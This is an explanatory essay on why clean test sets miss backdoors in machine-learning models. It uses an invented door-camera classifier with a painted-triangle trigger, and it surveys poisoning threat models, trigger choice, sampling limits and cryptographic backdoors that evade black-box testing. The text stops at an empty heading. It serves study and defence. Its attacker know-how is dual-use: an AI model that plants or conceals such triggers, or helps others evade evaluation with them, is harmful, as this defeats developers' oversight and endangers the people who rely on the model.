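# Why clean test sets miss backdoors triggered by inputs they do not contain

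## Test sets, poisoned data and the marked house door

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as any other. Some sources call a backdoor a trojan. The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out that a program may behave normally for everyone except the person who types the attacker's secret password. Research on backdoors in machine learning began to grow rapidly in 2017, though *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) traces an early example to 2013.

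Developers normally check a model by scoring it on examples it did not see in training. This finds many kinds of fault but is close to useless against backdoors, because the score measures only how the model behaves on the test examples, and those do not contain the trigger.

### Training and the held-out score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. To make one, developers collect examples, such as photographs, and give each a label, which is the answer they want from the model. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) in small steps to bring its outputs on these examples closer to the labels. Developers don't write a rule for telling a cat from a dog. The model may pick up any regularity in the examples that links inputs to labels, whether or not the developers knew it was there.

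A good result on the training examples proves little, since a large model can simply memorise them. So developers withhold some examples and score the finished model on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the logic of this holdout method. The tester computes the empirical error,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ and yᵢ are the n withheld inputs and their correct labels, and ℓ is a penalty (in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). What the tester would like to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over the whole population that the inputs come from. Nobody can calculate that directly. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, explains, nobody knows the exact form of the population or can draw an endless stream of examples from it, so the empirical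 error has to stand in.

A model's score on a test set is a good estimate of how often it will err on new inputs from the same population if the test examples had no influence on the model, are independent draws from that one fixed population, and are numerous enough. That population, with the frequency of each kind of input in it, is the test distribution. Much of the progress in machine learning rests on this result. But using the score to predict how the model will do in use also assumes that later inputs will come from the test distribution. That may be roughly true in ordinary circumstances, but an attacker has every reason to make it false.

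### A triangle on a door

A company sells door cameras containing a model that labels each photograph "normal" or "report" (the example and its numbers are made up). The model should label a courier with a parcel "normal" and a man working at the lock with a crowbar "report", which sends the householder an alert. The company trains the model on 50,000 photographs from many contributors. Of these, 100 show doors with a small painted triangle, and all 100 are labeled "normal", even though some show somebody forcing the lock.

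In the training data, the triangle always appears with the label "normal", so the model learns that association along with correct ones about couriers and crowbars. Months later, the attacker paints a triangle on a door of their choice and breaks it open in full view of the camera. The model returns "normal", so no alert goes out.

The attacker has used data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. The triangle is the trigger, and the backdoor makes the model answer "normal" when the triangle is present. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 100 in 50,000, or 0.2%. Chen and colleagues added about 50 tampered pictures to some 600,000 in a face-recognition data set, a rate below 0.01%, and the resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Recognizing faces is a different task from classifying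 doors, but the invented 0.2% rate is not low by comparison.

The company checks its model on a clean test set, which contains correctly labelled held-out examples without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of these examples that the model gets right. The attacker also cares about the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. In the door case, it makes sense to count only photographs that should be labelled "report", because even a model without the backdoor would label a quiet door with a triangle "normal", and counting it would inflate the rate. The company can compute clean accuracy whenever it likes, but to measure the attack success rate it would need photographs of break-ins at doors with triangles, and only the attacker knows that triangles matter.

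If the company had instead drawn its test photographs at random from the same poisoned set, the test would probably have included a few photographs with triangles and false labels. Answering "normal" for these would have counted as correct, so this test set, which is not clean, would have been no better at exposing the backdoor.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, write the attacker's task as a single minimisation:

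minimise R_s + λ₁·R_b + λ₂·R_p.

Here R_s is the rate at which the model gets ordinary inputs wrong, R_b is the rate at which the trigger fails to produce the attacker's answer, and R_p is the rate at which a person or program would spot the tampered examples. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much R_b and R_p matter to the attacker. The company's clean test estimates R_s. The attacker also wants R_s to be low, so a good score on that test is one of the attacker's goals.

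In clean-label poisoning, every tampered example keeps a label that a human checker would accept, so a checker would not find a man with a crowbar labelled "normal" among the company's photographs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers this the more realistic assumption in some settings. For instance, people can submit files to a malware-analysis service, but antivirus software decides which of them count as malicious. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, because if the attacker can only send in quiet doors with triangles, the model can classify them all correctly without using the triangle. Li and colleagues describe an early clean-label attack whose designers had to alter the pictures first to weaken the ordinary cues.

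### Other ways for a model to go wrong

Much of the older work on data poisoning aimed simply to make the model bad at its job. NIST calls this availability poisoning and gives the example of an attack on spam filters, in which the attackers fed the filter spam full of words from legitimate mail until it began to block legitimate mail as well. Putting random labels on ten thousand of the door photographs would be a similar attack. The model would get worse at everything, and its held-out score would drop. NIST says that developers can usually detect such attacks by watching the standard performance figures, so a clean test set is useful here, although it reveals the problem only after the company has paid for the training. Terms vary between sources. The documentation of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection that began in 2019, uses "data poisoning" for the general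 practice of manipulating training data to make an AI ineffective, and distinguishes backdoors from it by their specificity.

An adversarial example is an input altered after training to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A burglar might study the untampered door camera model and work out a pattern of dots that, stuck on one particular door, changes the answer from "report" to "normal". A backdoor can produce the same result, but its trigger can be any shape the attacker chooses and works equally well on different doors, whereas an adversarial pattern depends on the model and usually on the individual picture. Gao and colleagues add that triggers hold up better against changes of viewpoint and lighting. The closest relative of a backdoor is the universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools an untampered model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues liken it to a "ghost" backdoor,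 since the weakness exists without anyone having put it there. However, the attacker can only use patterns that the model happens to be vulnerable to, and the success rate is usually much lower than a backdoor's.

Conditions can also change for innocent reasons. Snow falls, the company starts selling in a country where front doors look different, or a new camera has a wider lens. NIST uses the term out-of-distribution for data collected at a different time, and perhaps under different conditions, from the training data. The held-out score does not cover these cases either, so in one respect a backdoor is an extreme instance of a familiar problem, a difference between the test distribution and the world. But with a backdoor, someone chose the difference. Snow causes errors for householders at random, and they complain. The company can also anticipate snow and photograph doors in winter. It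 has no comparable way to guess that the trigger is a triangle, and no customer will come across the fault by accident unless triangles appear on doors for other reasons.

### Who can plant a backdoor

The door attack required only the ability to submit photographs, but other attackers have more access. Li and colleagues group the scenarios by whether the customer gets data, training or a finished model from outside.

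| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the customer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of data | Part or all of the training examples | Everything, including the chance to clean the data before training |
| Firm hired to train | The training data and the training procedure, but not the model's design, since the customer would notice a change | The returned model, which the customer can train further on clean data of its own, and the handling of inputs |
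| Supplier of finished models | The data, the training and the model itself | The handling of inputs; also the model, if the supplier hands over the files and does not merely answer queries |

The contributor is the weakest of these attackers. Chen and colleagues assume a contributor who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data, such as a single dishonest member of a company's data-collection team, and their attack still worked. The hired firm and the supplier also control the data, so they can do anything a contributor can do by tampering with it.

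The hired firm controls the whole training run, and Gao and colleagues report attack success rates close to 100% in this setting. *Impart* (2024), which proposes a backdoor attack on image classifiers, assumes that the customer uploads data, model and training plan to a cloud platform, gets a poisoned model back, evaluates it with clean test data and puts it into service. The attack therefore has to get past the customer's evaluation.

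*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) considers an attacker who chooses the poisoning rate and technical settings, such as the number of passes over the data, and uploads the finished model to a public model hub. According to TrojAI's documentation, a backdoor can also come from a careless vendor, a break-in at the vendor, or someone who alters the model in storage or on its way to the user. Many developers retrain a published model slightly for their own purposes, and a backdoor can survive this.

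*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that 48.1% reported using third-party models and adapting them by further training, while 24.3% reported using no third-party models. These figures measure exposure to third-party models, not how many of those models carry a backdoor.

Gao and colleagues list other ways to insert a backdoor, including tampered software libraries and dishonest participants in a shared training run. An attacker may also change a model's stored parameters while it is running, which no test before deployment could catch.

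### What makes a good trigger

The triangle is a good choice of trigger. According to TrojAI's documentation, a trigger must be rare in the model's normal operating environment, the model should behave normally on inputs without it, and the trigger is most useful if the attacker can control it where the model operates. The triangle, which takes a brush and about a minute to paint, meets all of these conditions, as does the often-cited sticker that makes a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

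A doormat would be a bad trigger for the door camera. Many test photographs show doormats, so the model would label any burglar standing on one "normal", clean accuracy would fall, and the company would look for the cause. Lightning in the background is rare enough to avoid this problem, but the attacker cannot make it appear on a given evening.

TrojAI's documentation allows an exception here. A trigger may occur naturally, as long as it is present only at times when the attacker knows what they want the model to do. A burglar could in principle use the street decorations of a festival held once every ten years as the trigger, and plan to work that week. The burglar would need to know the festival's date but would not need to paint the door. This is slightly at odds with NIST's remark that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data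 and the "testing data" (by which NIST means the inputs that reach the model in use, not the developer's test set).

TrojAI's first condition, that the trigger be rare, is the one that matters for testing. If the triangle were common on doors, a fair sample of door photographs would include it, some of those photographs would show break-ins, and the company would see the model fail on them. An attacker who follows this condition therefore considers what the test set is likely to contain and picks a trigger that hardly ever appears there. The company finds no triangles in its held-out photographs because the attacker chose a rare mark, not because of bad luck in the sampling.

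## Theory: why a clean sample does not test the trigger

Imagine a list of every photograph that a door camera could ever take, and write D(x) for the frequency of photograph x in the test distribution. The expected error is then a weighted sum,

R(f) = Σ D(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x)),

where y(x) is the correct label for x and ℓ is again 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a photograph has frequency zero, the model's answer to it adds nothing to the sum, right or wrong.

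Suppose for the moment that triangles never occur on doors in the test distribution, and that we have two models. The first comes from honest training. The second gives the same answer as the first on every photograph whose frequency is above zero, but answers "normal" for any door with a triangle. The two sums are then equal term by term, so the models have the same expected error. They also get the same score on any test set the company draws, however large, because they give the same answer to every photograph in it.

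A better grader would not help. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves a limit on every test that uses a random sample of inputs and the system's outputs, whether a fixed rule or another language model does the scoring. If a clean system and a tampered one behave identically on the evaluation distribution, no such test can tell them apart at any sample size. If they differ a little, the limit depends on ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same set of input-output pairs. With N samples, a test's chance of flagging the tampered system can exceed its chance of flagging the clean one by at most Nε. If the two door-camera models disagree on one photograph in a million, ε is one in a million, and a test with 10,000 photographs has a difference of at most 0.01 between those chances, compared with 0 for a coin flip.

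The same paper proposes comparing digital fingerprints of the system's components with a trusted list, which takes no samples. That would catch a model file that somebody swapped in storage, but it would not help the door company. The company's own training run produced the backdoor, so its trusted list would contain the backdoored model's fingerprint.

### Who sets the frequencies

In practice a few doors do have triangles on them. The error rate in use is then a mixture,

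R_use = (1 − q) · R_clean + q · R_trig,

where q is the share of photographs that show a break-in at a door with a triangle, R_trig is the error rate on those photographs (here the same thing as the attack success rate), and R_clean is the error rate on everything else. Say that R_clean is 4% and R_trig is 95%. If q is one in a million, the error in use is 4.00009%. On the doorstep that the burglar has painted, on the night of the burglary, q is 1 and the error is 95%.

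The attacker sets q by painting the triangle, and also sets how often it appears in the training data. The triangle therefore has a frequency of 0.2% in training, about one in a million in the test distribution, and 100% at the door the attacker targets. Only the test frequency affects the company's score.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, model the training data as a mixture of the same kind, with a share ρ of triggered examples and a share 1 − ρ of clean ones. They measure the trained model's error separately on clean and triggered inputs. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, both errors stay within a constant multiple of an untampered model's error on clean inputs. A company that tests only on clean inputs measures only the first of these errors.

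Models that nobody has tampered with have a related problem. The usual guarantees assume that inputs are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda* that someone who supplies the inputs can break both assumptions by submitting ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, then submitting that picture repeatedly. If the model errs on 2% of pictures, finding a mistake takes 50 tries on average, so over 10,000 submissions the model gets about 9,950 wrong, or 99.5%. To keep that figure to 5%, the model would have to err on only about one ordinary picture in 10,000.

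Repeated attempts can be risky, though. In Goodfellow's example, a person who keeps trying to fool the face-recognition system at a guarded entrance with different patterned glasses is likely to be arrested. An attacker with a backdoor doesn't need to experiment on site, because they chose the mistake in advance and can reproduce it at any door.

### Ten thousand photographs

The company collects 10,000 fresh photographs and labels them correctly, and the model gets 96% right. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 10,000), about 0.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 0.4 points either way. If one photograph in a million shows a break-in at a door with a triangle, the chance that the set contains at least one such photograph is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. Even if the set contains one, the resulting error changes the score by only 0.01 points, about a fortieth of the margin.

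A perfect result would not rule out failures either. Suppose the company counts only the failures it fears most, such as open burglaries labelled "normal", and finds none in 10,000 random photographs. The formula for the margin then gives zero, which can't be right for a finite sample. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, criticises the formula for this and derives a better bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent draws is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting e^(−pm) equal to 5% gives p = ln(20)/m, which is about 3 in 10,000 for this sample. So the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on random photographs is below about 3 in 10,000.

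The bound depends on the assumption that photographs are drawn independently from a single distribution, which Langford notes nobody can verify. It therefore applies to the next random photograph, but not to one that a burglar has arranged. A model that fails on one random photograph in a million has an error rate well below the bound, yet it can still fail in 95% of break-ins that use a painted triangle.

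Newer methods still assume a fixed deployment distribution. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims to bound the chance of meeting a kind of failure that the developer has not seen before. The bound applies only to inputs from that distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who changes the inputs to trigger a backdoor. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for drawing conclusions about deployment from an evaluation: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items. The door company can enlarge its sample by taking more photographs. The sample may even have been representative on the day of the test, but the attacker makes it unrepresentative afterwards by painting a door.

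Real backdoored models don't agree perfectly with clean ones on ordinary inputs, because the tampered data changes the training a little. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained clean and backdoored versions of four large image classifiers on each of two standard collections, one of everyday objects and animals and one of German traffic signs. On the 10,000 test images of objects and animals, the accuracy of the two versions always differed by less than 0.2 points, and one backdoored model slightly outscored its clean version (93.24% against 93.15%). The triggers worked more than 99% of the time. On the 12,630 traffic sign test images, one model's accuracy was 99.02% when clean and 98.47% when backdoored, a larger difference than chance would explain. But someone who had only the backdoored model would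 have had no clean score to compare with its 98.47%.

### Three ways to build the test set

The 10,000 fresh photographs were collected separately, which many developers don't do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the basic trick of machine learning is to split the data one has into a training set and a test set. If the company holds out 10,000 of its 50,000 photographs at random, about 20 of the 100 tampered ones will land in the test set, all labelled "normal", which is also the backdoored model's answer. Suppose 10 of the 20 show somebody forcing the lock. A model without the backdoor would answer "report" for those 10 and be marked wrong on all of them. So the split test set does contain the trigger, and the backdoored model gains 0.1 percentage points from it.

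Checking the labels by eye might expose the tampering, though not if the attacker had used clean-label poisoning.

To look for suspicious patterns in the collection instead, the company would have to know what counts as suspicious. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) treats the trigger as another feature of the data, so every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Suppose that locksmiths hang an orange card on the door handle while they work. Photographs of someone forcing a lock beside an orange card are then correctly labelled "normal", and the company wants the model to learn from them. Like the triangle, the card is a small mark that goes with "normal" even when someone is at the lock. To tell the two marks apart, the company has to know that locksmiths use the card.

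The company could also build a test set of hard cases, with snow, darkness, masks, stickers and graffiti. This is a good way to find accidental weaknesses, because unusual things appear more often in the set than on the street. It helps against the backdoor only if a tester thinks of staging a break-in at a door with a triangle on it. Suppose the set includes 200 staged break-ins at marked doors, with 40 different marks, and one of the marks is a triangle. The model will probably fail on all five triangle photographs. This changes the score by only 0.05 points, but a tester who breaks the results down by mark will find five failures out of five. Without a triangle, the set is no more useful against the backdoor than the fresh sample.

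Tests against adversarial examples have a similar limit. Goodfellow explains that testers usually start from randomly chosen natural images and search for the worst case only within a permitted set of changes, typically small ones. That set may not include a trigger such as a painted triangle.

| Test set of 10,000 | Break-ins at doors with triangles | Effect of the backdoor on the score |
|---|---|---|
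| Fresh sample, correctly labelled | 0.01 on average | None, 99 times in 100 |
| Random split of the poisoned collection | About 10, labelled "normal" | Up by about 0.1 points |
| Hard cases chosen by testers | None, unless a tester thinks of triangles | None, or down by about 0.05 points |

### How rare the mark has to be

The attacker would like a mark that never turns up in testing, but they can put up with some visibility. In a fresh, correctly labelled sample, the expected number of errors that the backdoor causes is

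test size × trigger frequency × attack success rate,

where the frequency counts only inputs on which the attacker's answer is wrong (in the door case, break-ins at marked doors). For 10,000 photographs and a success rate of 95%, this gives the following figures.

| Trigger frequency | Expected errors from the backdoor | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 points |
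| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.09 points |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 0.9 points |

The score falls slightly less than the error count suggests because the model would have got 4% of these photographs wrong anyway. With a margin of 0.4 points, a company that looks only at the score has no reason to worry about a trigger that appears in 1 in 1,000 photographs. The trigger would have to appear in about 1 in 230 for the score to fall by as much as the margin.

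Reading the errors one by one is a much more sensitive check. At a trigger frequency of 1 in 100, the model makes about 490 errors, and nearly one in five shows the same mark, which is hard to overlook. At 1 in 1,000, nine or ten of about 410 errors show it, and a patient reader might still notice.

A common mark also hurts the attacker during training. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the results. Its "edge-case" backdoors target inputs that are unlikely to be in the training or test data. In one experiment, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes "truck", and the honest participants' standard image collection contained no Southwest planes. The researchers then gave some honest participants correctly labelled Southwest planes,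 leaving the attacker with 50% or 10% of the edge-case pictures. In all five tasks they tried, the backdoor became weaker as the honest share grew, though at 50% the attack was still fairly strong. They think that honest training on the same inputs erases the backdoor. If triangles were common on doors, honest contributors would send in correctly labelled break-ins at doors with triangles, and the model would learn from those too.

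Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should choose an input that never occurs. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues leave out inputs of probability zero, arguing that completely foreign inputs are easier to detect than rare ones. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) rates a backdoor on a class of inputs that developers don't consider as probably the stealthiest kind in terms of the data distribution. Both can be right because detection depends on the check. A test set won't contain a camel on the doorstep, but a program that compares each incoming photograph with the training data will measure a bigger difference for the camel than for a triangle.

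Besides being rare, the trigger must be easy for the model to separate from ordinary inputs, or the backdoor will lower clean accuracy even if the trigger never appears in the test set. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) trained a classifier that does little more than add up weighted pixel values on small grey pictures of clothing. Its clean accuracy was 84% without tampering and stayed at 84% when the trigger was a checkerboard or a watermark, both of which worked every time. Two triggers designed so that no weighted sum of pixels could pick them out lowered clean accuracy to 67% and 77%. Two networks with several layers, which are more flexible, learned these triggers better and lost only 1 to 4 points of clean accuracy, so a more flexible model gives the attacker a wider choice of triggers. Theorists have studied this effect of model flexibility as a question of memorisation capacity.

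Wang, Kundu and colleagues analyse mathematically what makes a trigger separable, assuming that it shifts every input by the same amount in the same direction. For a given size of shift, the best direction is the one in which the clean data thin out fastest. When the clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, the shift has to grow roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of training examples. But if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, any shift in that direction works, however small. For example, if the camera's casing always blacks out one corner of the photograph, an attacker who could make a single pixel there slightly grey would have a trigger that no householder could see and no clean photograph contains.

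Lowering the poisoning rate ρ also tightens their bound on clean error and loosens their bound on triggered error. The model's error on its own poisoned data is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ) in the first bound and by 1/ρ in the second. At the door example's 0.2%, these factors are 1.002 and 500. So a model that fits the poisoned data well is almost sure to do well on clean photographs, but the guarantee that the trigger will work is very loose. These are upper bounds on error, and real attacks often do far better. The results on the best trigger are for a fixed poisoning rate and a growing training set, and Wang, Kundu and colleagues leave open what happens as the rate shrinks towards zero. That question matters because Chen and colleagues' attack worked at a rate below 0.01%.

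### Collecting more photographs

A bigger test set could include the trigger, but it may need to be very large. If one photograph in a million shows a break-in at a door with a triangle, the company needs about 3 million correctly labelled photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) generalises this arithmetic, showing that detection depends on the number of queries multiplied by the trigger rate. If the product is far below 1, the evaluator is "statistically blind", and detection becomes possible only when the number of queries is around one divided by the rate.

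Even 3 million photographs would help only a company that examined individual errors. A company that relied on the error rate would need to notice a shift of one millionth in a rate that is already 4%. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* gives a general formula that allows for telltale events that a clean system also produces. It requires (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) samples, where δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake. With ε at one in a million and δ at 5%, this is about 7 trillion samples.

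The company also has to pay for every photograph and label, while the attacker can make the mark many times rarer just by adding a second brushstroke. If the mark has never appeared on any door, no number of random photographs will include it.

### Trying random marks

Testers can digitally add marks to photographs of break-ins and check whether the answer changes, but there are too many possible marks to try them all. A patch of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can have 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. At a billion patterns a second, testing every pattern for one patch size in one position would take about 40 trillion years.

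This calculation assumes that only the exact pattern works, which is usually false. *CBD* (2023), which proposes a backdoor detection method, starts from the observation that practical triggers have to be robust, so inputs close to a triggered one also tend to get the attacker's answer. If the backdoor still fires when up to 10 of the 100 squares are wrong, a random patch has about one chance in 6 × 10^16 of setting it off, which is still too small for a random search to succeed. With 20 wrong squares allowed, the chance is about one in 2 billion. With 30, it is about one in 25,000, and a tester could find the backdoor in an afternoon.

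A program can also search more efficiently than by guessing at random. A classifier normally gives a probability for each label, so if a partly correct mark raises the probability of "normal", the program can keep the changes that help and discard the rest. It can use many photographs at once, because a trigger works on almost any door. Huster and Ekwedike found that an alteration computed to fool a poisoned model on one picture also tends to fool it on others, more so than with a clean model. This kind of search for a small input change that forces a finished model to give one output is called trigger inversion.

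*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* shows that choosing each query based on earlier answers cannot raise the chance of detection above the number of queries times the trigger rate. This limit applies when inputs that nearly match the trigger get the same answer as any other input without it. An attacker who controls the training can try to arrange this, and cryptographic methods can hide a trigger from an evaluator with unlimited queries but limited computing power. A painted triangle is harder to hide because it has to work at dusk, from an angle, and when the burglar has painted it badly. The model must therefore respond to many rough triangles, and a tester needs to find only one of them.

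## Theory: proofs about how well a backdoor can be hidden

The burglar's triangle works only if the model can learn an extra rule about triangles and still classify ordinary photographs as well as before. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a model has room for such a rule. Their attacker resembles the dishonest contributor of door photographs, who adds a mark to random break-in photographs, labels them "normal" and submits them to the company, which does the training. The proofs assume that there are two possible answers, that the mark never changes the correct one, that the model can represent a rule that gets every clean example right, and that training picks a rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

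### Room for a second rule

Suppose the camera model boils each photograph down to three numbers. F measures signs of force and V measures signs of an ordinary visit, both between 0 and 1, and T is 1 if the door has a triangle and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes

score = 3F − 3V + wT

and answers "report" when the score is above zero. On clean photographs T is always 0, so the weight w has no effect, and training on clean photographs gives no reason to prefer one value of w to another. If w is −6, a man with a crowbar at a marked door (F = 1, V = 0, T = 1) scores −3, which means "normal". No photograph with a triangle can score higher than that, and every clean photograph gets the same score as before.

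Once the training set contains break-ins with triangles labelled "normal", training pushes w towards strongly negative values, because a rule with w at zero misclassifies those photographs. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs as the toy model does. If there are d inputs but the clean data vary in only s directions, an attacker can put the mark in one of the d − s unused directions without reducing accuracy on clean data.

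The number of tampered examples that guarantees success is of the order of

(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker tolerates failure, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility (the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way). The number of clean examples does not appear. In this idealised setting the company can't dilute the attack by collecting more honest photographs, and the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero, which is the case that Wang, Kundu and colleagues left open.

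The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random pattern works as a trigger with high probability if the input dimension is large enough compared with s, the number of directions in which the clean data vary, because the pattern then lies almost entirely outside those directions.

Memorisation capacity extends the analysis beyond linear classifiers. It depends on a correct rule, a class of rules that the model could learn, and a test distribution. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one of the two answers to each set, the class contains a rule that gives those answers on those sets and matches the correct rule on the test distribution with probability 1. Such sets must have probability zero in the test distribution, since a rule can be wrong on any of them and still match the correct rule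 with probability 1. In the toy model, "photographs with a triangle" is one such set.

Two theorems link this number to backdoors when we count only the sets that the attacker can produce by marking inputs. They show that a successful attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least 1. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once, each with its own target answer. For the linear classifiers above, the capacity is at least d − s, and for any class it is at most the VC dimension.

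### Where no backdoor can succeed

The capacity is zero for linear classifiers with no constant term, like the toy model, when every small region of the input space has some positive probability under the clean data. Suppose ordinary doors had marks of every degree of triangularity, in every combination with crowbars and parcels. Any change to w that added the extra rule would then move some clean photographs to the wrong side of the line.

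However, full coverage protects a model only if the model is no more flexible than the correct rule requires. Manoj and Blum give an example in which inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rules switch between two answers as the number grows. If the correct rule switches 4 times and the model can switch up to 10 times, the model can give the attacker's answer at 3 single points, using two extra switches for each. The capacity is 3 even though the clean data cover the whole range, because a random draw has no chance of hitting one exact point. Large neural networks are probably closer to this case than to the linear one, since they can memorise even random labels.

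A learner can also detect a backdoor in a linear classifier if the trigger is small enough. Suppose every clean example lies at least a distance γ from the boundary between the classes, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner caps the norm of the weights at 1/γ and requires every training example, clean or tampered, to have a score of at least 1 on the side its label demands. The trigger would then have to change an input's score by at least 2 to move it from one class to the other, but it can change the score by at most 1. No permitted classifier therefore fits a training set with enough tampered examples, and the remaining training error is a sign of tampering. This method doesn't help against large triggers.

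### Training against every mark

In adversarial training, the learner judges a rule on each example by its worst result over a family of permitted changes to that example. Manoj and Blum prove that this can expose a backdoor in the training set if the learner knows the family of marks the attacker chooses from.

Suppose 5,000 of the company's 50,000 photographs show break-ins with honest labels, and the company's family of marks includes the triangle. A backdoored rule answers "normal" on all 5,000 once the worst mark is on the door, so its error under this stricter scoring is at least 10%. A rule that ignores triangles gets at most the 100 tampered photographs wrong, about 0.2%. Minimizing this error in training therefore leads to the rule without the backdoor. If the attacker had submitted many thousands of tampered photographs, no rule would score well, and the company would have good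 reason to reject the collection. In a trial on handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that training error under this scoring rose with the share of poisoned examples, and that classifiers with low training error also did well on new digits, including marked ones.

This condition is demanding. A company that already had triangles on its list of suspicious marks could also have tested for the backdoor by staging a few break-ins at marked doors and checking the answers. Manoj and Blum also acknowledge that finding the worst mark for every photograph can take too much computation.

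Manoj and Blum also ask whether a learner could skip searching for tampered examples (filtering) and instead train in a way that makes the backdoor harmless (robust generalisation). They prove that the two tasks need nearly the same amount of data. If an algorithm can remove enough tampered examples while keeping almost all the clean ones, then training on what remains gives a classifier that resists every mark in the family, provided at most a third of the examples were tampered with. An algorithm that learns a resistant classifier can also be turned into a filter, provided at most a sixth were. For example, a classifier that answers "report" for a break-in at a marked door disagrees with the false label "normal", and the disagreement identifies the tampered photograph. A training method therefore cannot avoid the problem of finding the bad data. Manoj and Blum's main open problem is to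 find a setting where both the filtering and the adversarial training can run efficiently.

### A signature in place of a triangle

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a much stronger attacker, one who trains the model. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to build a model for approving loans. The bank can check accuracy on held-out applications, but the firm may have kept a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

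They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest firm's models from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a number that sets the length of the secret keys. The test fails if the difference between its probabilities of outputting "tampered" for the two kinds of model shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

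The strength of the definition depends on what the tester is allowed to see. A tester with *statistic access* sees only averages such as the expected error, which is roughly what a clean test set provides. A *black-box* tester can submit any input and see the model's answer. A *white-box* tester gets the complete description of the model, including every weight.

In the black-box case, the attacker uses a digital signature, a string of bits attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. In the door example, the dishonest firm would start with an ordinary model and add a signature checker that runs beside it. The checker reads the signature from, say, the last binary digit of certain pixel values, and treats the rest of the photograph as the message. Changing those digits makes no visible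 difference. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and returns "normal". Otherwise, the system returns the model's answer.

The proof is that the original and tampered models differ only on photographs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one without the secret key would have forged a signature. Cryptographers can build signature schemes that resist forgery if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is a standard assumption that nobody has proved.

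Unlike a company with only a clean sample, this tester can design and submit billions of photographs, using earlier answers to choose each one, and still has practically no chance of finding the backdoor. Search methods that look for a mark by keeping whatever raises the probability of "normal" don't work either, because a nearly correct signature fails the check just as a random one does. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove non-replicability, which means that someone who has collected many triggered photographs still can't make a new one, because each photograph needs its own signature, whereas anyone who sees a trigger like a triangle painted on a door can copy it.

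An engineer who reads the model's weights might recognise the checker and conclude that the model has a backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide the checker. But even with full access to the model, the engineer could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The customer also cannot count on further training to remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same output on every input and does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step.

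### Tampering with the random numbers

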